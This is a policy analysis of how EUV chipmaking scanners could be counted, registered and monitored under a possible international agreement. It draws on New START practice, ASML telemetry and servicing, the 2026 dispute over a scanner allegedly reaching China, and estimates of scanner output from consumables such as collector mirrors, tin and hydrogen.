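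Customs records are a second, independent source. The 2026 half-year figures imply average prices of about 231 million euros for a Low-NA scanner, 396 million for a High-NA scanner and 83 million for an immersion DUV scanner. In a country that imports few chipmaking machines, such as Japan at Rapidus's scale, one EUV delivery could show up as a jump in the monthly value of imports from the Netherlands. In Taiwan or South Korea, it would not stand out among the other purchases. International trade statistics also put scanners in the same class as much other chipmaking equipment, and one scanner may cross the border in several consignments. Deliveries within the European Union, such as those to Intel in Ireland or to imec, produce no export declaration.

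Companies often announce their first EUV scanner or their first High-NA one, but seldom announce later ones. Plans for new fabs are worse evidence because companies sometimes drop them. The 2023 ASML map, for example, includes an Intel site in Magdeburg, Germany, that Intel has since abandoned.

Public sources support an estimate of roughly 340 to 370 EUV scanners ever delivered, with most of the uncertainty over early models and machines not yet running. An error of about 8 per cent is tolerable when estimating the world's chip capacity, but it is too large for detecting one missing machine. The American suspicion in 2026 was about a single scanner. Only ASML and the owners, who know each machine by its serial number, could notice that one was missing.

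### How quickly the count goes out of date

ASML booked 32 EUV sales in the first half of 2026, or one every five or six days. At that rate, a count of 314 scanners is 1 per cent too low within three weeks. ASML had probably sold about 18 more by early October.

The pace is also rising. ASML (2026) puts its capacity for the year at around 65 Low-NA scanners and had booked 29 by the end of June. If it books the other 36 by December, the year's Low-NA sales alone will equal about a fifth of the 314. Retirements barely slow the growth, since ASML counts only 26 to date.

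Company plans can't replace a missing count. In 2023 Maas and colleagues expected ASML to ship 90 Low-NA scanners a year by 2025 or 2026, but it booked 44 in 2025. The parties to an agreement would do better to set a single baseline date and list every scanner ASML has built by then, including those in crates, in ASML's own laboratories and out of use.

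## Declaring each machine from delivery to scrapping

A baseline list of scanners would be out of date within weeks unless somebody recorded every later delivery, move and retirement. Arms control has a tested method for this. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until February 2026, gave every missile and bomber an identifier and required each side to tell the other about changes. Many of its rules would work for scanners with little modification, but no agreement applies them to chipmaking machines, so the scanner rules and deadlines suggested here are illustrations.

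### What counts as a scanner

The simplest rule, declaring every complete EUV scanner, would not cover parts. A scanner is shipped in pieces, so there is no complete machine to declare during shipment. An owner who kept ordering spare parts could assemble most of a second scanner without declaring one. A state building its own machine would mainly want the parts it cannot make, such as the mirrors and the light source.

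The parties should declare the main modules separately: the light source with its laser and collector mirror, the projection optics (the mirrors that shrink the mask's pattern onto the wafer), and the stages that carry the mask and the wafer. A scanner has about 100,000 components, according to Tom's Hardware, so the declaration can leave out pumps, cables and other parts that any industrial supplier sells.

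EU export law already covers "specially designed" components of controlled machines, but people can disagree about what that includes. In 2026 American officials told Bloomberg they had information that ASML had exported equipment used to transport EUV machines. ASML's denial covered EUV machines and anything "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". Both statements could be true, because a transport frame is not used in the machine. A list of named modules would leave less to argue about and could include transport frames.

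The parties would also have to decide when a set of crates counts as a scanner. New START's negotiators faced a similar problem because the United States keeps its missiles in separate stages. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an American commentary for the Senate, explains that they counted the first stage as the missile. The projection optics would be a suitable part to count as the scanner, because each machine has one set, which normally stays in it for its working life, and only Carl Zeiss SMT makes them. The collector mirror would be a poor choice because tin from the light source dirties it and engineers have to replace it regularly.

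Under this rule, a spare set of projection optics would count as a scanner. ASML needs spares for repairs, so the agreement could exempt a small fixed number. New START did something similar with test bombers, allowing each side no more than ten because inspectors had no right to examine them.

For every kind of module, inspectors could also check that the totals balance:

made − destroyed = in scanners + spare + in transit

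Suppliers would report how many components they had made, and ASML and the scanners' owners would report where those components were. Suppose Zeiss had made 400 sets of projection optics and inspectors had seen 20 destroyed, leaving 380. If ASML and the owners declared 360 sets in scanners, 12 spare and 6 in transit, the total would be 378, and inspectors would have to find the other two.

### An entry in the register

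Each scanner would have one entry. The following example is fictional.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | EX-0417 | Identifies the machine for life |
| Model | NXE:3800E | Gives its original performance |
| Main modules | Optics PO-0431, source LS-0588, stages WS-0420 and MS-0419 | Links the machine to the module accounts |
| Installed upgrades | Throughput package, 12 May 2028 | Shows any change in output |
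| Site and bay | Example Fab 3, bay 14 | Tells an inspector where to look |
| Owner | Example Semiconductor | Shows who must report changes |
| Status | Operating since 3 February 2028 | Separates working machines from idle ones |
| Last confirmation | 9 September 2028, by an inspector | Shows how old the evidence is and who supplied it |

A scanner's serial number must never change. New START let each side choose its own form of identifier, and the United States planned to use tail numbers for its bombers, but neither side could change a number after declaring it. If a canister hid a missile's number, the owner had to repeat the number on the outside of the canister. ASML could repeat the module numbers on a scanner's casing. But an outer label proves little about what is inside, so inspectors would want to compare it with the numbers on the modules when engineers open the machine for service.

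Scanners in crates, under repair or in storage should also count towards a cap. New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The second limit stopped either side from keeping a large reserve that it could quickly bring into service. If a cap covered only operating scanners, an owner could build up such a reserve.

### Reporting changes

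| Event | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment | ASML | 14 days before the projection optics leave the factory |
| Installation | ASML and the owner, separately | 5 days after the scanner enters service |
| Relocation | ASML and the owner, separately | 30 days before dismantling, and again on arrival |
| Upgrade | ASML and the owner, separately | 5 days after completion |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | 30 days before the transfer |
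| Long shutdown | Owner | 5 days after the scanner has stood idle for a month |
| Retirement | ASML and the owner, separately | 30 days before dismantling |

Some of these periods come from New START. Each side had five days to report removing a missile from its launcher, and a missile could spend no more than 30 days in transit between declared sites. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that this gave the United States time to watch with its satellites. Under an earlier treaty, American monitors had permanently watched the gates of a Russian missile plant. Inspectors could do the same at ASML's factory in Veldhoven, which ships only one or two EUV scanners in an average week.

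Counting each scanner from when its projection optics leave the factory would end the confusion between scanners shipped and scanners booked as sales. It would also cover deliveries within the EU, which need no export licence. Machines that stay in ASML's own laboratories would need entries too, perhaps under the same small exemption as the spare optics.

Relocation should be hard to hide. ASML told American officials that customers cannot dismantle, move and reinstall a scanner without its help. If so, ASML would know about every move beforehand, and inspectors could compare ASML's notice of the move with the owner's. Resale is easier to miss because a scanner can be sold without being moved, for example when one company buys another's fab.

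A long shutdown may only mean that demand has fallen, but an idle scanner is also the easiest to strip for parts. New START dealt with a similar problem for bombers that the United States kept in sealed storage in Arizona. Inspectors looked inside one bomber of each type and put tamper-proof seals on the weapons bays, so on later visits they only had to check the seals. Inspectors could likewise seal a stored scanner's mask and wafer openings and the panels over its main modules.

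### Retired machines

Owners have the most reason to fake a scanner's retirement, because only retirement lowers the count. ASML refurbishes and resells older DUV machines. It may well strip old EUV scanners for spare parts, but too little is public for outsiders to tell.

One way an owner could prove that a scanner has been retired is to destroy its main modules in front of an inspector, who would first check each serial number against the register. Scratching a mirror's reflective coating might not be enough, because a specialist could strip the mirror and coat it again. Engineers would have to break the glass or ceramic body underneath.

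The other way is to return the machine to ASML, which would sign for every module. The modules would then be registered separately as spares, and ASML would be responsible for them until it reused or destroyed them. Returning a scanner would not free a place under the cap, since the projection optics would still count. This would frustrate owners who wanted to replace an old scanner quickly, but without this rule ASML could refurbish the returned machine and deliver it to someone else as an extra.

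The baseline should list every module of the 26 machines already retired. Chinese engineers have reportedly salvaged parts from older ASML machines, so a scanner that no longer works can still be a source of parts. ASML may have lost track of some parts from its earliest development models. It would do better to declare them missing at the start than to let inspectors discover the gap later.

### How New START worked in practice

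Within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, each side gave the other a full list of its weapons and bases. They then exchanged updated lists every six months and notices of individual changes in between. By February 2023 they had exchanged 25,449 notices, nearly six a day.

A scanner register would probably need fewer notices than New START, which involved roughly 2,100 a year. It would need about 940 a year, assuming seventy deliveries with three notices each, one upgrade to each of 314 scanners with two notices each, and fifty other events with about two notices each. If ASML also reported three replaced modules per scanner each year, the total would rise to about 1,880, not far below the treaty's.

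Inspectors checked the lists by sampling. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) describes 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. These ten came at short notice, and inspectors could pick one missile at a base and count its warheads. Neither side knew which missile the other would choose, so large-scale cheating was risky.

Random sampling is much less likely to catch one false entry than several. If inspectors checked 31 of 314 scanners at random, they would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a single false entry, and about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten. But the scanners probably stand at only two or three dozen sites, so inspectors making 18 visits a year could check every serial number within about two years. Even then, they would catch only declared machines that were missing or did not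 match their entries.

In some ways a scanner is easier to account for than a missile. It stays in one bay for years and needs regular visits from its maker's engineers, whereas missiles are designed to move and hide, and a submarine can carry them out of sight for months. Only one party declared each missile, but ASML and the owner can both report on a scanner, and because their interests differ, they would have to lie consistently to falsify an entry.

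In other ways a scanner is harder to monitor. Satellites could photograph missile silos and bomber bases, and New START forbade both sides to interfere with the satellites. A satellite can't photograph the machines inside a fab, and scanner crates look much like other air freight. Scanners also change more during their working lives, as engineers replace modules and install upgrades. Inspections would also be less reciprocal, because both parties to New START had weapons to show each other, but China has no ASML EUV scanners. It would be asking to look inside other countries' fabs while, at first, having little to show in return except its own EUV programme.

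New START failed politically before it expired. Baker (2023) found no known major failure of detection in the system. But the US State Department (2025) says that Russia refused inspections from 2022 and stopped sending notices and data after February 2023, while claiming it would keep to the limits. The United States withheld its own data in response. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) reported that the treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. A source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said that Moscow and Washington still had no dialogue on the subject six months later.

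Russia could cut off its data just by deciding to stop sending it. A state that left a scanner agreement could order its fabs to stop reporting, but ASML would still know what it had delivered, and it would know much about the machines' condition for as long as its engineers serviced them. The register would lose accuracy gradually rather than all at once.

### Who should keep the register

ASML already has most of the information. It says it knows the location of every EUV scanner it has ever built, and no other organisation could fill in the upgrade and module fields without its help. Chipmakers already trust it with details that they hide from competitors. But its revenue depends on selling and upgrading the machines that an agreement would limit. A rival government has no particular reason to believe ASML's records, even if they are perfect, as the American accusation in 2026 showed.

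The Dutch state could make ASML's reports compulsory, for instance as a condition of its export licences, and punish false ones. It would have less power over owners in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, who could refuse to report a resale or to admit Dutch inspectors. China would also have reason to doubt Dutch neutrality after the SMIC affair. The Dutch state is a reasonable choice for protecting commercial secrets, since its licensing officials already handle confidential sales documents.

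An international body would start with no data, but China would probably trust it more than either of the others. Scher and colleagues expect that under their draft treaty the United States and China would continue to verify compliance independently, so neither would have to rely entirely on the common inspectors. Chipmakers would worry most about leaks, because inspectors from a rival's country could estimate a fab's capacity if they learned how many scanners it had and which upgrades were installed. Baker notes that negotiators of nuclear agreements also had to protect commercial secrets and national industries, yet nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. Fab locations are already public, so the sensitive information is about the equipment inside.

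Under New START, either side could publish overall totals, but identifiers, coordinates and site diagrams stayed confidential unless both agreed to release them. A scanner register could likewise publish the world total and keep each machine's bay and upgrades secret. Totals by country would be more contentious, because in a country with a single EUV owner the national figure would reveal that company's count.

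Cryptography could reduce the amount of data that leaves ASML. For each entry, ASML would add some random text and compute a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the entry. The random text would prevent outsiders from working out the contents from the code. The international body would hold all the codes, and ASML would reveal only the entries that inspectors chose to check. ASML could not then rewrite an old entry unnoticed, though it could still make a false entry or leave a machine out.

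The best arrangement is probably for ASML and the owners to report separately, with ASML compelled to do so by Dutch law, and for an international body to hold the official register and carry out inspections. Nuclear safeguards already work roughly this way. Governments keep national accounts of nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks them. Taiwan would need a special arrangement like the one it has with the agency, which inspects its nuclear facilities although Taiwan is not a member.

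## Checking location and operation through telemetry and servicing

Inspectors might see a particular scanner once or twice in two years. ASML receives information about it far more often, because the machines send the company operating data (telemetry) and its engineers work on them inside customers' fabs. ASML collects this information to keep the scanners productive, not to verify a treaty, but in 2026 it relied mainly on this information to defend itself against an American suspicion that one of its EUV scanners had reached China.

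### What a scanner reports

An EUV scanner has to take measurements constantly to print. Before each exposure, it locates alignment marks from earlier layers and maps the height of the wafer's surface. During the exposure, it tracks the energy of the light and the position of both stages. Other sensors monitor the tin droplets, the laser, the vacuum and the temperature of the mirrors. The machine also keeps counters, an error log and the recipe for each job, which includes the mask's identifier, the dose and the layout of exposures on the wafer.

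Most of this data goes to the fab's own control computers, and some goes on to ASML, whose engineers use it to diagnose faults remotely. According to Tom's Hardware, the scanners communicate with ASML continuously. In a document it circulated in Washington, quoted by Hindustan Times, ASML claims automatic detection of "any interruption, abnormal behaviour, or loss of connectivity".

ASML has not said which readings leave the fab, how often, or how much data customers can withhold. Chipmakers guard their recipes closely, so ASML probably receives more data about the machine's condition than about the work it is doing. ASML does learn some production totals. Its *Strategic report* for 2025 says that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA scanners by the end of that year, a number the company could only have obtained from the machines or their owners.

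ASML also has not explained how it knows where each scanner is. Satellite navigation works badly deep inside a concrete building, and a network connection shows only roughly where data enter the network. ASML presumably relies on its delivery records and on the engineers who visit.

### Servicing and moving a scanner

EUV scanners need frequent visits from engineers, who replace collector mirrors, droplet generators and worn laser parts, and then recalibrate the machine. ASML has staff at more than sixty locations, including sites in Taiwan, South Korea, Ireland, Oregon, Arizona and Idaho, all of which have fabs on the EUV map. In an article on the 2026 dispute, republished by Hindustan Times as *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, The Economist reported that ASML's own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs.

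An engineer's visit is better evidence of location than a data link, because the engineer sees the machine in person and can read the numbers on its modules. Spare parts provide another record. ASML says it reuses 90 per cent of the parts returned from the field and from its factory, across all its products. An agreement could require such returns, so that a fab received a new collector or droplet generator only in exchange for the old one. This would make parts much harder to hoard, although the parties would need a procedure for parts that break beyond recognition.

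However, the engineers are not neutral witnesses. They work for the company whose machines are being monitored, they owe its customers confidentiality, and many live in the fab's country, where the government could pressure them. Large chipmakers also have their own technicians, who can do some of the routine work.

Moving a scanner takes several months. Engineers have to shut down the light source, remove the tin, purge the hydrogen and return the vacuum chambers to normal pressure. They lock the stages in place, separate the modules and pack them to protect the mirrors from dust, shock and damp. One machine fills roughly 250 crates (Silicon Canals, *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates*) and three jumbo jets (Fortune, 2024). The new site needs a floor that hardly vibrates, a space below for the laser, and supplies of hydrogen, cooling water and about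 a megawatt of power. After reassembly, the engineers align the laser with the droplets, check the optics and print test wafers until the layers line up with those from other machines.

ASML's claim that customers cannot move a scanner without its help refers to the skill required, not to a lock that prevents the move. An owner acting alone would probably damage the machine, but a state that had hired former ASML engineers and would accept some loss of performance might have more success. Taking a scanner apart to study it is also much easier than making it work again somewhere else.

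| Evidence | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, with the wafer counter rising | The scanner exists and is exposing wafers | Which chips it prints, and for whom |
| Connected but idle | The scanner has power and somebody is maintaining the link | Why it is idle |
| No connection | Something has changed | Whether the cause is a network fault, a power cut, the owner's decision or dismantling |
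| An engineer's visit with matching module numbers | The scanner was there that day | What has happened since |
| A full recalibration | Somebody has moved the scanner or replaced a major module | Which of the two, without a visit |

Even if ASML could read the whole recipe, it could not identify the chip from it. The recipe contains an identifier for the mask, but only the fab and its customer know which product that mask is for. The size of the exposure doesn't help much either. A Low-NA scanner prints a field of up to 26 by 33 millimetres, which one large AI processor may nearly fill, but a fab will also fill it with several copies of a small phone chip to save time. Scanner telemetry alone therefore cannot show whether a fab has moved capacity from phone chips to AI chips, though someone with the mask pattern or the customer's order could tell the two apart.

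A lost connection is less of a problem for tracking a scanner's location than for measuring its output. Since nobody can move a scanner and restart it within a day, inspectors could wait several days before treating a lost connection as suspicious, which would spare them from investigating every network fault. But if the agreement counted EUV passes, they could miss more than 10,000 passes during a two-day gap on a machine that exposes 220 wafers an hour. They would then need a counter that keeps a running total while the connection is down.

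### The American suspicion of 2026

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, met ASML's leaders several times, including in April 2026. He raised his concern that an EUV scanner might have reached China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. The conversation also covered ASML's investments in the United States, and both Lutnick and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, later described it warmly on LinkedIn without mentioning the scanner. Privately, ASML went into what Bloomberg called "crisis mode" and prepared its document for Washington, titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". The document gave the count of scanners and described their automatic monitoring and the difficulty of moving one.

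The story became public on 18 June. By then, senior administration officials were also claiming that ASML had shipped to China special equipment for transporting EUV scanners and components that could be used in them. They declined repeated requests for proof, saying that the information and its sources were too sensitive, and would not say whether they had seen evidence of a complete scanner. They also declined to answer when Bloomberg asked why, if they had such evidence, the United States had not punished anyone or tightened its policy.

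ASML denied both claims, and its shares fell by as much as 2.7 per cent the next day. It has never published the records behind its document, such as serial numbers, sites and connection logs. It had a good commercial reason to withhold them, because some would expose its customers' capacity, but without them outsiders could judge only a summary.

The Dutch government took ASML's side without making findings of its own. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told reporters on 19 June that any investigation would be a matter for customs and the public prosecutor, and that the government had not started one. The foreign ministry told Shah and colleagues that it enforced its licensing rules strictly and "steps in where necessary". Sjoerdsma met Lutnick in Washington on 23 June, though The Straits Times' account of the visit mostly covers the MATCH Act. On 2 July he told The Economist that his government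 was still not investigating. By then ASML had repeatedly asked for the American evidence and received none.

People briefed on the allegation described it to The Economist as "unverified" but "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole scanner had gone to China, but some believed that parts might have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Others suspected that the dispute was really about older DUV machines.

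No public finding had settled the matter by early December. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said of European export controls that "there is no leakage", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Two days later, *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported an interview in which Fouquet repeated that ASML knew the location and operating state of every EUV machine. The headline refers to a thorough check of all 314 machines, but the text mentions only a list that ASML had supplied.

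### Why ASML's data did not settle it

ASML's records are good evidence about the scanners it knows it delivered. If one of the 314 had stopped sending data for months, ASML's engineers would have noticed, and so would the chipmaker that paid 200 million dollars for it. It is therefore very unlikely that anyone has secretly removed a working scanner.

Telemetry cannot check the claim about components, because an uninstalled mirror sends no data. ASML's systems could not show what one of its suppliers had sold to a middleman, and the company's denial covered only what ASML itself had shipped. To check for such sales, an investigator would need the suppliers' production and delivery records, or access to the place in China where the parts had supposedly ended up.

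In an interview that AIChief republished, Fouquet also answered reports of reverse engineering by saying that "you first need to have the machine", and that there was none in China. Engineers do need a complete scanner to copy one, but they can learn a great deal from a single module or from former colleagues, so the absence of a complete machine doesn't rule out the transfer of parts or knowledge.

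American officials also distrusted ASML, which supplied the telemetry and held the only copy. Officials in the Biden administration had been frustrated when the company sped up deliveries of DUV machines to China shortly before new controls took effect, which was legal. Trump's officials raised this again and accused ASML of putting short-term profit before national security. They also said it was helping SwaySure, a Chinese partner of Huawei, become less vulnerable to American rules.

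Because the United States kept its evidence secret, ASML could not know what it had to disprove. A photograph of a crate, an intercepted message and a customs record would each need a different answer. The document's title said only that there was "no indication" of a scanner in China, which is the most that monitoring known machines can support. Perhaps no data would have satisfied officials who were also pressing ASML over its DUV sales. A neutral inspectorate might at least have checked the 314 scanners and then reported that only the parts remained in question.

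That would have taken some cooperation from the accuser. Nuclear inspectors sometimes receive secret intelligence from governments and use it to decide where to look, without publishing it. An EUV inspectorate could do the same, but it would still need the right to visit suspected sites in China, which a register limited to ASML's customers would not provide.

### Making the data credible to a rival

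China would have even less reason than the United States to accept ASML's word about scanners in Taiwan, South Korea or Arizona. None of the measures below is in force for scanners, but most have counterparts in arms control.

**Signed data.** A sealed device inside the scanner could sign each report with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that nobody had altered the report. If the device numbered its reports, a missing one would leave a visible gap. The worldwide network that monitors for nuclear tests already signs the data from its stations, so that the host country cannot change it unnoticed. A signature does not prove that the readings are accurate, though, because the device would also sign false readings that somebody fed it.

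**Independent sensors.** Inspectors would therefore want a second measurement that did not pass through the scanner's own electronics. The simplest is a meter on the power supply, since a scanner that is making light draws far more electricity than an idle one. (The next section covers a similar check using materials.) An owner faking a scanner's activity would then have to falsify two independent records so that they agreed minute by minute. Fab owners would worry that the sensors could be used to spy on them. Arms-control engineers address this concern by supplying several identical devices and letting the host choose at random which to install and which to take apart.

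Tamper-evident seals suit parts that engineers seldom open, such as the projection optics, where a seal could stay intact for years. Engineers would break a seal on the light source at every service, so a broken seal there would not be evidence of tampering. Inspectors could also put cameras on the few doors and hoists large enough for a scanner's modules. These would record other equipment coming and going, but not the production floor.

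During visits, inspectors could check module numbers and seals and watch a wafer go through the machine. They might also identify the scanner by its optics. Every set of projection mirrors has its own tiny errors, which the scanner measures so it can correct for them. The pattern of these errors could in principle serve as a fingerprint that is harder to copy than a serial number, but nobody has publicly tested this as a verification method.

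Random visits alone would be slow to find a missing machine. Suppose the scanners stand at 30 sites and one goes missing for six months. If inspectors made 18 visits a year, as New START allowed, and chose each site at random, there would be a 74 per cent chance that no visit in that time was to the right site. With 90 visits a year, the chance would still be 22 per cent. Telemetry makes a small inspectorate more effective because inspectors can use it to choose where to go. They could keep some visits random, so that an owner whose data looked perfect might still be inspected, and spend the others on scanners that had stopped reporting or whose power use did not fit their reports.

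The data can be useful without revealing much. For location, a daily signed message with the serial number and one of a few status codes would be enough, and it could travel over a one-way link that nobody could use to access the fab's systems. Output is more sensitive, since a competitor who knew a fab's weekly wafer count could guess its costs and perhaps the date of its next product. The device could store the detailed count internally and release only a quarterly total, or only whether the total was below the permitted limit. During visits, fabs could cover screens and neighbouring machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets factories protect secrets this way, through a practice called managed access, as long as they find another way to answer the inspectors' question.

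If ASML designed the device alone, China would again have to trust ASML, but if Chinese engineers helped, the scanners' owners would fear a hidden channel. The most likely compromise is a simple device with a published design. ASML, the owners and the main parties could all examine the device before the inspectors sealed it. Fitting it to more than 300 working scanners would take at least a year or two, because fabs would want to wait for planned maintenance.

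### Withdrawing service and disabling machines

Because the scanners need constant maintenance, ASML could respond to a breach by refusing upgrades first, then spare parts, then all visits by engineers. Any government that can instruct ASML could order it to do this.

There is no reliable public estimate of how long an EUV scanner would run after that. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese fabs would degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but this refers to DUV machines and the article gives no source. EUV scanners are more complicated, so they would probably deteriorate faster. A capable owner could delay this by cleaning components, running the machines gently and stripping some scanners for parts to repair others.

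A fab's stock of spares would strongly affect how quickly the threat worked. Suppose a fab has 20 scanners whose collectors each last six months and are on average half worn. Those collectors have 60 scanner-months of use left, and ten new spares would add another 60. If nothing else failed first, the fab could run all 20 scanners for six months or ten of them for a year. With only two spares, it could run all 20 for less than four months. To make the threat work quickly, the parties would have to limit how many spares a fab could keep. Chipmakers would object because a missing part can idle a very expensive machine.

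Remote disabling would be faster. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML could shut down its EUV scanners remotely and had reassured Dutch officials of this when they discussed a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. ASML and TSMC declined to comment. Neither has publicly described how a remote shutdown would work, or whether an owner could restart the machine afterwards. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had said more generally to CNN in 2022 that an invader would find TSMC's fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers.

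If such a switch stops a scanner only on command, the owner can cut the connection first. If the scanner instead needs fresh authorisation every 60 days, say, cutting the connection only delays the shutdown, but a long network failure or a political dispute could halt a fab that had followed the rules. Hackers would target either design, and a state that held the scanner might eventually find a way to bypass the switch. The switch could also undermine monitoring, because an owner who fears a remote shutdown has a strong reason to disconnect the scanner. Monitoring data should therefore travel separately from any channel that can control the machine.

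Withdrawing service creates the same problem more slowly. Once the engineers leave, their reports stop, and ASML may no longer learn whether a scanner is running, idle or dismantled. The machines could also be taken apart and studied. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times, cites a pseudonymous lithography veteran on a proposed American servicing ban. He or she expects that ASML's DUV machines in China would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a would-be Chinese competitor, which could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and mine their data. A state that lost its EUV service might do the same with its more advanced machines.

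The threat is also more believable against some owners than others. ASML would lose little if it stopped serving a small research centre. If it stopped serving TSMC, it would cut off most of the world's supply of advanced processors, including those for the states enforcing the agreement. If a large owner breached the agreement, a smaller penalty, such as delaying deliveries or upgrades, would be easier to carry out. None of these penalties would affect China's own EUV programme, because the only ASML service China depends on is for its DUV machines.

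## Estimating a scanner's output from parts and materials

A registered scanner's output depends on how hard its owner runs it. Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* summarises an ASML conference talk which reported that 92 to 102 EUV scanners exposed about 11 million wafers in the second quarter of 2021. Each scanner therefore averaged about 1,250 EUV passes a day, a pass being one exposure of one whole wafer. The best daily output was about 2,500 passes, so owners could have raised production a good deal without buying another machine.

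A scanner's counters record its use, but a suspicious rival would want to check them against something the owner does not control. Mirrors get dirty, membranes age, and the fab has to keep buying hydrogen, resist and spare parts from other companies. Inspectors could compare those companies' records with the output the fab declares. It is hard to convert a worn mirror or a litre of resist into a number of wafers, because a scanner uses some materials whenever it is switched on and wears out some parts only when it makes light, while the fab uses resist with every wafer.

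### How many light pulses a wafer needs

Each tin droplet that the laser hits gives off one pulse of EUV light. The scanner fires pulses in bursts as it sweeps across the wafer, pausing between fields and between wafers. The number of pulses one pass needs depends on the dose, which is the light energy the resist must receive, measured in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²).

We can estimate a scanner's output from two throughput figures for the same machine. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* lists at least 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 mJ/cm² and 135 at a second dose. Chen's figures for the next model imply that the second dose was 30 mJ/cm².

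- At 20 mJ/cm²: 3,600 / 170 ≈ 21.2 seconds per wafer
- At 30 mJ/cm²: 3,600 / 135 ≈ 26.7 seconds per wafer

The extra 10 mJ/cm² takes 5.5 seconds. If exposure time is proportional to dose, the wafer receives light for 11 seconds at the lower dose and 16.5 at the higher, and the machine spends the other 10 seconds on movement. At 50,000 pulses a second, one pass needs about 550,000 or 820,000 pulses. The light would be on for 52 or 62 per cent of the time, which fits the typical duty cycle of 60 per cent given in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017).

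A fab that switched to a more sensitive resist could thus cut its pulses per wafer by a third. A stronger light source also reduces the number of pulses needed. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts the NXE:3800E's source above 500 watts, twice the power of the source in the NXE:3400C. If it fires at about the same rate, each pulse carries twice the energy and a pass needs about half as many.

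### Collector mirrors, tin and laser parts

The collector mirror sits closest to the plasma and takes the most damage from it. *EUV optics lifetime* (van Kampen, 2016) reports that a layer of tin one nanometre thick absorbs about a tenth of the light. Hydrogen flowing through the chamber slows the tin ions down. Some of the hydrogen splits into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror to form stannane, a gas that the pumps can remove. But some of the stannane breaks down and redeposits its tin.

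Collectors last much longer than they used to. Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, reports that they lost 0.6 per cent of their reflectivity per billion pulses on the NXE:3300B, 0.4 per cent on the NXE:3350B and 0.15 per cent on the NXE:3400B, even though the light source's power tripled to 250 watts over the same period. Chen reports that by 2021 a collector lost 10 per cent over 200 billion pulses, or 0.05 per cent per billion. Chen equates those pulses with 46 days, which assumes that the source never pauses. At 820,000 pulses a pass, 200 billion pulses are enough for about 240,000 passes, or a little over six months at the average rate of 2021.

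The owner has some choice over when to replace a collector mirror, because the scanner can compensate for a dirty one by moving the wafer more slowly. Counting mirrors alone could therefore mislead inspectors, so they should measure how much reflectivity each returned mirror has lost. ASML supplies the collectors, and specialists such as the German company optiX fab (2013) coat and refurbish them. A refurbished mirror works as well as a new one, so the records would have to cover recoated mirrors as well as new ones.

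The droplet generator melts tin and forces it through a filter and a fine nozzle. In 2019 the average generator in customers' fabs ran for more than 700 hours, Fomenkov reports, so a scanner available 90 per cent of the time needed about eleven a year. Newer machines can take on tin while they run, which removes one reason for replacing the generator. Owners may not need ASML for every refill. *Refill and replacement method for droplet generator* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2021), a patent held by TSMC, describes a refill procedure.

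Tin droplets keep flying while the laser pauses, and a catcher collects those the laser misses. Tin consumption therefore depends on how long the source is ready and is a poor measure of how many wafers the scanner exposes. A droplet 27 micrometres across weighs about 72 nanograms, so 50,000 a second use 13 grams an hour, or about 110 kilograms in a year of continuous running. A year's supply costs a few thousand dollars at ordinary metal prices, and any metal dealer could supply that much tin, although the fab needs a purer grade. ASML also plans to raise the droplet rate to almost 100,000 a second with a generator now in development, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*.

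The drive laser, which Trumpf builds, amplifies its beam in four stages powered by radio-frequency generators. Neither company publishes how often its parts need replacing. Fomenkov and colleagues mention only an early industry target of 30,000 hours, more than three years, for the most critical parts of the whole light source. Wear on the generators probably depends on how many hours they are switched on, and wear on the beam's mirrors on how many pulses they reflect. Such parts fail too rarely for inspectors to estimate a year's output from replacements, but a fab that claimed a scanner had been idle would have to explain why the scanner needed a new amplifier.

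### Hydrogen and electricity

*Hydrogen Recovery in EUV Lithography* (Bailey, 2023), an article from the vacuum-equipment maker Edwards, reports that an EUV scanner uses around 600 litres of hydrogen a minute, measured at standard pressure. That is 315 million litres a year, or about 28 tonnes. The hydrogen flows steadily, mostly through the light source, so consumption depends on how long the scanner was on and hardly at all on how many wafers it processed.

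Industrial gas companies supply the hydrogen, but other machines in the fab use it too, so inspectors would need a meter on each scanner's supply line. Hydrogen purchases will become less informative as fabs begin to recycle the gas. Edwards sells a system that recovers 70 to 80 per cent of it, and at 80 per cent, five scanners need only as much fresh hydrogen as one does without recycling.

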